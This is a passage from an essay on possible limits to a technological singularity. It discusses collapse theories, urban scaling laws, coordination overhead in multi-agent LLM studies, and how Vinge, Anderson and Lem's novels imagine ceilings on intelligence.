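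Another objection is that past collapses were local. Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, argue that the falls of Babylon, Angkor and Chichén Itzá were local events, after which neighbours and successors reorganised what was left. When the Western Roman Empire fell, the Eastern one flourished. They were answering a different theory from Tainter's, and his definition of collapse does cover local cases because it is about political structures. But the objection matters for a singularity, because one country's collapse would not stop AI research in the others.

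### Cities and the need for faster innovation

In cities, additional links seem to do more good than harm. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, a team that included the physicist Geoffrey West, compared cities of different sizes within the same country or region. They fitted the formula

*Y* = *Y*₀*N*^*β*,

where *N* is a city's population and *Y* is some total, such as its wages or the length of its roads. When *β* is above 1, larger cities have more per person.

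| Measure | *β* | Change per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| New patents, United States | 1.27 | 21% more |
| Serious crimes, United States | 1.16 | 12% more |
| Total wages, United States | 1.12 | 9% more |
| Total employment, United States | 1.01 | 1% more |
| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | 11% less |
| Petrol stations, United States | 0.77 | 15% fewer |

If every possible link between residents produced something, *β* would be close to 2. The values between 1.1 and 1.3 suggest that people gain from having more potential contacts but use only a small fraction of them.

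Bettencourt and colleagues then assumed that a city spends its resources on maintaining its present population and adding to it. If each resident costs *R* a year to maintain and each new one costs *E* to add, the population grows according to

d*N*/d*t* = (*Y*₀/*E*)*N*^*β* − (*R*/*E*)*N*.

This is the growth equation with exponent *p*, minus a term for upkeep. When *β* is below 1, the city stops growing at a fixed size. When *β* is above 1 and the city starts out large enough, its population goes to infinity in a finite time. Such a city would run out of resources first, so it would stagnate and then collapse unless a major innovation reset the equation.

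Each reset allows a shorter period of growth than the last, because the period shrinks in proportion to *N*^(1 − *β*). Bettencourt and colleagues estimated it at roughly 50 years for a city of a million. With a *β* of 1.15, it would be about 35 years for a city of ten million. They concluded that innovation must keep getting faster for growth to continue.

The pattern across cities is well established in the United States, where most of the fits use about 270 to 360 urban areas, but it is less certain elsewhere. In *A unified theory of urban living*, Bettencourt and West (2010) warned that data are poor or lacking for very fast-growing cities, such as those in China or India. Jackson and Criado-Perez cite a *β* of 0.87 for crime in India, which means that larger cities there have less crime per person, the opposite of the American pattern.

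Comparing different cities in the same year also doesn't show what happens to one city as it grows. For that, Bettencourt and colleagues relied mainly on New York, whose growth rate rose in shorter and shorter bursts. The bursts fit the equation with a *β* of 1.09, but one city's history could fit for many reasons, including changes in immigration.

The last step assumes that extra output becomes extra people. That stopped being true with the demographic transition, and world population stopped growing hyperbolically decades ago without collapsing. A city needs ever more frequent innovation only if it is to keep growing faster than exponentially, and it can slow down instead.

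### Burnout or balance

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, extend the argument from cities to planets. They suggest that the internet is turning the world into a single city, with a *β* above 1 for the whole of civilisation. The time between necessary innovations would then keep shrinking until it was shorter than the time an innovation takes. Missing one deadline would cause a collapse, which they call burnout. A civilisation could instead see the danger in time and deliberately put stability ahead of growth. Their small examples of such a change are the repair of the ozone layer, the moratorium on whaling and the fall in nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000.

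They also calculate that if *β* is between 1 and 2, a civilisation that meets every deadline can go on indefinitely. If *β* rises above 2, perhaps because AI systems come to do most of the interacting, infinitely many innovations would have to fit into a finite time, as in Ord's Zeno condition. But the threshold is 2 only if each cycle adds about the same number of people. If the population doubles each cycle, each cycle is shorter than the last by a fixed percentage, and their total length is finite for any *β* above 1. With a *β* of 1.2 and a first cycle of 50 years, all the deadlines would fall within about 390 years.

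Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that there is no evidence yet for their hypothesis and list the assumptions it depends on. The weakest assumption is probably that a civilisation behaves like a city. Jackson and Criado-Perez object that a civilisation contains many cities and governments at different stages, which can learn from one another's crises. They also expect governments to get better at managing growth, partly with AI's help.

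If the hypothesis were right, it would be a strong argument against an inevitable singularity, because both outcomes end the growth that was supposed to lead to one. At present, it is supported by good measurements of cities, but the rest is a series of analogies.

### Whether machines escape these costs

AI systems have some advantages over human organisations. A company can copy a trained agent in moments instead of spending months training new staff. Agents can read the same files, exchange messages almost instantly and work without competing for promotion. These advantages reduce the time and effort each link between agents requires, but they don't change the number of links.

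The broadest test, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups, covering tasks from financial analysis to software repair. Every set-up had the same total reasoning budget. Teams performed between 81% better and 70% worse than a single agent, and on average 0.3% worse.

The type of task explains much of the difference. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. Teams did badly at planning how to make objects in the video game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. One agent looked up a recipe and another checked the supplies, although a single agent could have done the job in three moves.

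Communication between agents also used up the budget. In the formula that Kim and colleagues fitted, the number of turns rises roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7. A team of three takes about 24 turns and a team of ten about 157. With their average budget of 4,800 tokens (pieces of words), that is about 200 tokens a turn for the small team and 30 for the large one. The figure for ten agents is an extrapolation, and a company with enough money could raise the budget. But in a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips is fixed, so the agents would have to share them.

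Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose after that. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they measured token use and not the quality of the applications, and an agent may use few tokens because it does little. They then tried Brooks's remedy, a small team of specialists under one coordinator. Quality and cost were similar to those of other team designs, but the work took longer.

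Copying brings a problem that human teams have to a lesser degree, which is that identical agents tend to make identical mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured this with a standard formula from statistics. If *ρ* is the correlation between agents' answers, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical, then *N* agents are worth only

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

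independent ones. With a *ρ* of 0.5, thirty agents are worth 1.9, and no number of agents is worth more than 2.

In the main experiments, thirty copies of a small model debating hard multiple-choice questions were worth about 1.2 independent agents. On mathematics problems with open answers, debating copies were worth 1.8. Copies that only rechecked their own work were worth about 6, so debate made the copies more alike. This was a problem because they also made the same errors. Of the changes tested, only mixing different models raised the limit on how many independent agents a group was worth.

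Li and Gu (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, also found diminishing returns when identical agents passed work from one to the next, which they attributed to coordination overhead. Bertalanič and Fortuna cite an earlier experiment in which the gains levelled off in teams of more than 1,000 agents.

These studies are good evidence against the idea that a million copies would do a million times the research. They are much weaker evidence about what a well-organised laboratory of AI researchers could do. Kim and colleagues tested at most nine agents, mostly in general-purpose arrangements, and all the models they used are far behind today's best. In the debates, every agent worked on the same question, whereas a laboratory would give its researchers different ones.

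In the models of an intelligence explosion, coordination overhead lowers *λ*, the exponent on research labour. If ten times as many agents made research four times as fast, *λ* would be about 0.6, and research would still accelerate as long as the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find was below 0.6. If extra agents added nothing, *λ* would be zero, and while ideas were getting harder to find, an explosion would have to come from better agents rather than more copies.

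Better agents may also need less coordination. Kim and colleagues found that more capable models did better in every arrangement, and that using a team tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks alone. A single agent keeps all it has learned about a problem in one memory, while members of a team have to summarise what they know in messages. One agent working a hundred times as fast as a person would avoid the 4,950 possible lines of communication among a hundred people, provided that the whole problem fits in its memory.

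## Vinge's novels as an illustration of limits on thought

Vinge's belief that superhuman minds were coming soon made it hard for him to write about the distant future. He liked scientifically careful stories on a grand scale, with empires spread across many stars. But he told Blaschke in *Vernor Vinge*, a 2003 interview, that such empires now seemed likely to come after the human era, while he was still writing for human readers. In Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, an interview from about 2012, he illustrated the difficulty by imagining explaining the 21st century to Mark Twain, who would catch up in a day or two, and to a goldfish, which never would.

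A novelist who shares this belief and wants human characters thousands of years from now must explain why superhuman minds didn't take over. A huge disaster could have pushed people back to simpler technology, or nature could make superhuman minds impossible where the characters live. Vinge chose the second explanation for his best-known books.

### The four Zones of Thought

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge divides the galaxy into four concentric layers, and minds and machines work better the further they are from the centre. The novel develops an idea he first used in his 1988 story "The Blabber", according to *A Book To Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction All Over Again* (Brown, 2017).

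| Zone | Where it is | What minds can do there | What ships can do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Around the galaxy's centre | Even human-level intelligence is impossible | The crew can't operate the ship, so it never leaves |
| Slow Zone | The next layer, which includes Earth | People think normally, but machines can't match them | Nothing travels faster than light |
| Beyond | Further out | Machines can match people | Ships travel faster than light |
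| Transcend | The outermost layer | Superhuman minds, called Powers, can exist | Nobody below understands what the Powers do |

SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* puts superhuman machines in the Beyond as well, but Vinge told Lightspeed that they are impossible there.

Travelling inwards is dangerous. In the Beyond, a ship travels faster than light by making many small jumps, and its computers take longer to calculate each jump as the ship moves inwards. In the Slow Zone, the faster-than-light drive fails. Ships that work near the border therefore carry an ordinary engine and equipment for freezing the crew, because the journey back could take several lifetimes.

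In *The Children of the Sky* (2011), a ship from the Beyond is stuck in the Slow Zone. *LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the ship's remaining computing ability at about the level of 2022. The young refugees who depend on it grew up with machines that did much of their thinking, and they think writing a program by hand is for small children. When one of them needs a cure for a disease, the refugees are surprised that the ship can't just produce one and that somebody will have to run experiments.

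Powers, the superhuman beings in Vinge's novels, have more to lose in the Slow Zone than lesser minds do. Vinge told Prometheus (1999), a libertarian science fiction newsletter, that a superhuman being entering the zone would have to die, suspend its operations or "become dumber".

The boundaries can also move. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a superintelligence called the Blight takes over whole civilisations. The heroes destroy it with a device that pushes the Slow Zone outwards by thousands of light years. This also ruins thousands of civilisations that relied on faster-than-light travel and intelligent machines, and trillions of people die. Just before the end, the hero's mind briefly expands far beyond its normal limits. *CountermeasureAndGodshatter* quotes the passage, in which Vinge compares this to the sea drawing back from a beach, "letting the brightness of thought reach here".

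The Zones confine Vinge's original difficulty to one part of the galaxy but don't remove it. He still has to describe the Powers occasionally, and he admits the problem in the novel's opening lines, quoted in matt.sh's *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep*: "Even the omniscient viewpoint quails."

### A ceiling outside the mind

The logistic curve can describe Vinge's Zones if the plateau, *K*, which is usually a fixed number, depends on where the mind is. Suppose *K* is 1 in the Slow Zone, and a mind with a capability of 100 arrives from the Transcend. The mind is far above its plateau, so its capability falls. With *k* at 0.1 a year, as in the earlier example, it drops to about 9.6 after one year and 1.6 after ten. Vinge's characters also lose their abilities, but much faster.

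This suggests a test for what limits a mind. If the mind improves when somebody moves it, its environment was the limit, and if it stays at the same level wherever it goes, the limit is its own design. A badly designed program would still be badly designed in the Transcend, at least until somebody rewrote it.

The Slow Zone's limit on machine intelligence is also far lower than any limit physicists have found. Landauer's limit allows machines far more efficient than a human brain, but in the Slow Zone no machine can match one brain, however much power it uses. A law that made all computation slower or less reliable should affect brains as well as chips, yet people there think normally, and Vinge never explains why.

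Vinge had an explanation for where the Zones came from but left it out of the book. Carl Feynman (1997) reported in *Re: A Fire Upon the Deep ending*, a message to an internet mailing list, that he had asked Vinge about it. Vinge confirmed that he had meant the Zones to be artificial, made by something as far above the Powers as the Powers are above us. He added that nothing in the novel depends on this.

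Artificial Zones would be a prohibition, like the permanent ban that Bostrom considered, with an enforcer too powerful for anyone to evade. They would show that one civilisation had reached superhuman intelligence and then decided where others could follow, not that superhuman minds are naturally hard to build.

### Thousands of years without a singularity

*A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) takes place entirely in the Slow Zone, about 8,000 years from now. The characters don't know that other Zones exist, so they think the limits they live with apply everywhere.

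Traders called the Qeng Ho travel between the stars at a fraction of the speed of light, frozen for most of each voyage. They have "culled the golden ages of a hundred civilizations" (*Read Two Chapters From Vernor Vinge’s A Deepness in the Sky*, reprinted by Tor.com, 2023). Civilizations on the planets they visit rise, collapse and rebuild, but none gets much further than the best of the others. Historians call our period the Dawn Age and remember it for its high hopes and naivety.

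*A Finite Future* (Walton, 2011) describes technology in which everything is built on older layers that people have patched for thousands of years. The Qeng Ho rarely need to write a new program, because somebody has almost certainly written it already. Instead, they need "programmer-archaeologists" who can find the old one and work around its faults. They also use an ancient clock, which they believe counts seconds from the first human step on the Moon. It really starts about fifteen million seconds later, at the beginning of 1970, which is the zero point of Unix, an operating system from the Dawn Age.

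The novel combines two limits. Civilisations that have advanced as far as they can collapse under their own complexity, as in Tainter's theory, and the Zone prevents anyone from building a machine that could break this pattern.

To explain the second process to Prometheus, Vinge imagined a large, peaceful civilisation of well-educated people who know a great deal about how societies fail. Nobody invades them, and they aren't running out of resources, but they keep making their economy more efficient, which uses up their spare capacity. If a factory keeps enough parts for thirty days, a ten-day break in supplies does no harm. If its managers cut the stock to two days, they save money every year, but the same break now stops production for eight days, and every factory that relies on its products may have to stop too. Meanwhile, interest groups win special rules for themselves that make the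 economy harder to change, and eventually a small breakdown spreads everywhere.

In the book the Qeng Ho arrive in time to save such a civilisation, or at least a few billion lives. Vinge noticed that if the rescuers restored everything perfectly, they would only put the planet back on course for the same disaster.

Vinge was more hopeful about recovery. Bostrom's cycle of collapse could go on for ever if each civilisation used up the ore that the next one needed, but Vinge expected such shortages only for fossil fuels. He told Lightspeed that ruined cities would be richer sources of metal than most natural deposits, with steel beams ready to use. Survivors would also know that advanced technology is possible, which their ancestors had to discover. He had come to agree with another novelist that parts of the Earth could recover to the level of 1800 to 1900 within one human lifetime.

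But quick recoveries also mean more chances of a singularity. If each of a hundred civilisations had an independent 5% chance of one, the probability of no singularity at all would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. For that probability to be at least a half, each civilisation's chance would have to be below 0.7%, so complexity alone would have to stop almost every civilisation at the same stage. Vinge avoids this problem by making a singularity impossible in the Slow Zone.

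People inside the novel can't tell which explanation is right. After so many failures, they reasonably conclude that thinking machines, like faster-than-light travel, are a "Failed Dream". This is true everywhere they have been, but not throughout the galaxy. Walton's earlier essay for Reactor, *A Deepness in the Sky, the Tragical History of Pham Nuwen* (2008), made much of this. At the end, the hero plans to look for greater possibilities at the galaxy's centre, but readers of the first book know that he would be heading for the Unthinking Depths.

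One limit in the novel already looks out of date. Walton lists machine translation among the things that the Slow Zone rules out. The Qeng Ho's enemies, the Emergents, get around this limit by infecting people with a virus that makes them obsessed with a single task, then using them as translators, programmers and analysts. *LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge* points out that these people's duties closely resemble those of today's language models. Translating the speech of unknown aliens would still be much harder than translating French, but ordinary machine translation has turned out to be possible on Earth, which Vinge placed in the Slow Zone.

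### A singularity offstage

Vinge had tried a different solution in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), which has no ceiling on intelligence. Its characters have spent long periods inside stasis fields, bubbles where time stands still, and come out to find everyone else gone. The story takes place about fifty million years after the previous book in the series, on an Earth that SF Encyclopedia likens to "an abandoned playground".

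Humanity has apparently gone through a singularity and left. A few people missed it, so Vinge can have human characters in the far future without ever having to describe the event.

The survivors, however, cannot tell from an empty planet alone whether their neighbours became something greater or died. If the participants in a singularity abandon everything that ordinary people can recognise, those who stay behind may find it very hard to distinguish the singularity from an extinction.

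### What Vinge thought the Zones meant

Vinge told Gizmodo, in *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens, it will be “very obvious”*, that the Zones were a way to turn the singularity from an event in time into a place. The Slow Zone corresponds to the period before the singularity and the Transcend to the period after. Normally, a story could include both only by following a civilisation through the change, but in the Zones both exist at once and a ship can travel from one to the other. He compared the singularity, a mystery about the near future, to the silent sky, a mystery about distant space.

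Vinge didn't think real space was divided into Zones. The Zones rested on what he called "a magical assumption", and he told McCauley (2009), in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, that they were just a fiction to make the stories possible. In the same interview, he called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future, and thought his forecast that it would arrive between 2005 and 2030 was on track.

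His remark to Gizmodo that "in reality we're all in the Slow Zone" seems to contradict this, since a singularity is impossible there. He probably meant only that there is no Beyond to escape to, and that nothing anywhere travels faster than light.

A reader who commented on Walton's earlier essay raised a better objection. If Earth is in the Slow Zone, Vinge must think that a world without a singularity is consistent with everything we have observed. He could therefore have made superhuman minds impossible everywhere and left out the other Zones. That would have worked for *A Deepness in the Sky*, whose characters never leave the Slow Zone, but not for *A Fire Upon the Deep*, whose plot requires superhuman minds near enough to threaten people and a reason why they can't reach everyone.

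### Anderson's dampening field and Lem's barriers

Clute (2020), in an introduction to a new edition of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, traces the Zones partly to Poul Anderson's novel *Brain Wave* (1954). In Anderson's story, at the end of the age of the dinosaurs, the Earth drifted into a region of space that weakens electrical signals. Most animals with brains died out, and the survivors evolved better neurons to compensate. When the Earth drifts out of the region in modern times, every animal becomes about five times as intelligent within weeks.

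This ceiling is also set by the environment, since moving a mind into or out of the field changes how well it can think. One character later flies a spaceship back into the field by accident, becomes too slow-witted to work the controls, and has to wait until the ship coasts out.

Anderson added a second limit that Vinge's galaxy lacks. Human explorers find that species from outside the field are only about as intelligent as people were before the change. Their brains worked well enough from the beginning that more intelligence brought too little benefit for evolution to favor it. This is also one explanation for why the real human brain stopped growing.

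A fivefold gain in intelligence also matters less to some characters than one might expect. A farmhand with a mental disability becomes a genius by the old standards, but everyone around him has improved just as much, so people still think of him as simple. His new intelligence does help him run the farm, which he does with his dog, two chimpanzees and an elephant.

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem placed the limits in the mind itself. *Golem XIV* (1981) consists mainly of lectures by a superintelligent computer. The American military built Golem to help fight wars, but Golem lost interest because it found military thinking logically inconsistent. It then began to raise its own intelligence. Lem's minds occupy levels separated by barriers, and a mind that passes a barrier can no longer communicate with those below. Golem delays its next step so that it can still talk to people. Another computer,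 Honest Annie, is already as far above Golem as Golem is above us.

Moving Golem to another part of the galaxy would not help it, because the barriers come from the way minds work. A mind can get past one barrier and continue to the next, so progress in Lem's world would consist of long periods without improvement, broken by sudden gains. An observer who saw a machine stop improving would not know whether it had reached its final limit or was about to improve again. Golem eventually falls silent, and the scholar who writes the afterword doesn't know why.

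### What a story can and cannot establish

A novelist who writes about a limit on intelligence has to decide where it is, what it does to a mind that reaches it and whether anyone can get around it, all of which someone who merely doubts the singularity can leave open. Vinge, Anderson and Lem gave different answers. A singularity is impossible on Vinge's Earth, can't happen on Anderson's until the planet moves, and may happen several times in Lem's fiction.

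Working out these details can expose a gap in an argument. Someone who attributes the failure of a hundred civilisations to excessive complexity, for example, may not notice how reliably complexity would have to stop them until they calculate it. Vinge valued this kind of exercise, and told Lightspeed that anyone with a definite idea of the future should also try to explain plausibly how it might fail to happen. His talk on a future without a singularity was the background to *A Deepness in the Sky*.

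None of this makes a ceiling more likely. Vinge put one in his galaxy because he needed human characters, and he would have needed it even if he had been certain that no such ceiling exists. Details can even mislead, because they make a story easier to imagine but less probable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that some natural limit will permanently stop machines from improving before they transform the world, and a 10% chance that such a limit, if it exists, lies at the human level. The probability of a limit like the Slow Zone's is then 3%, and adding the traders and their ancient software lowers the probability of the whole story further.

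The talk was easier to test than *A Deepness in the Sky*, because it listed symptoms to watch for. The novel's characters can find out whether the limit applies everywhere only by traveling far enough in the right direction.
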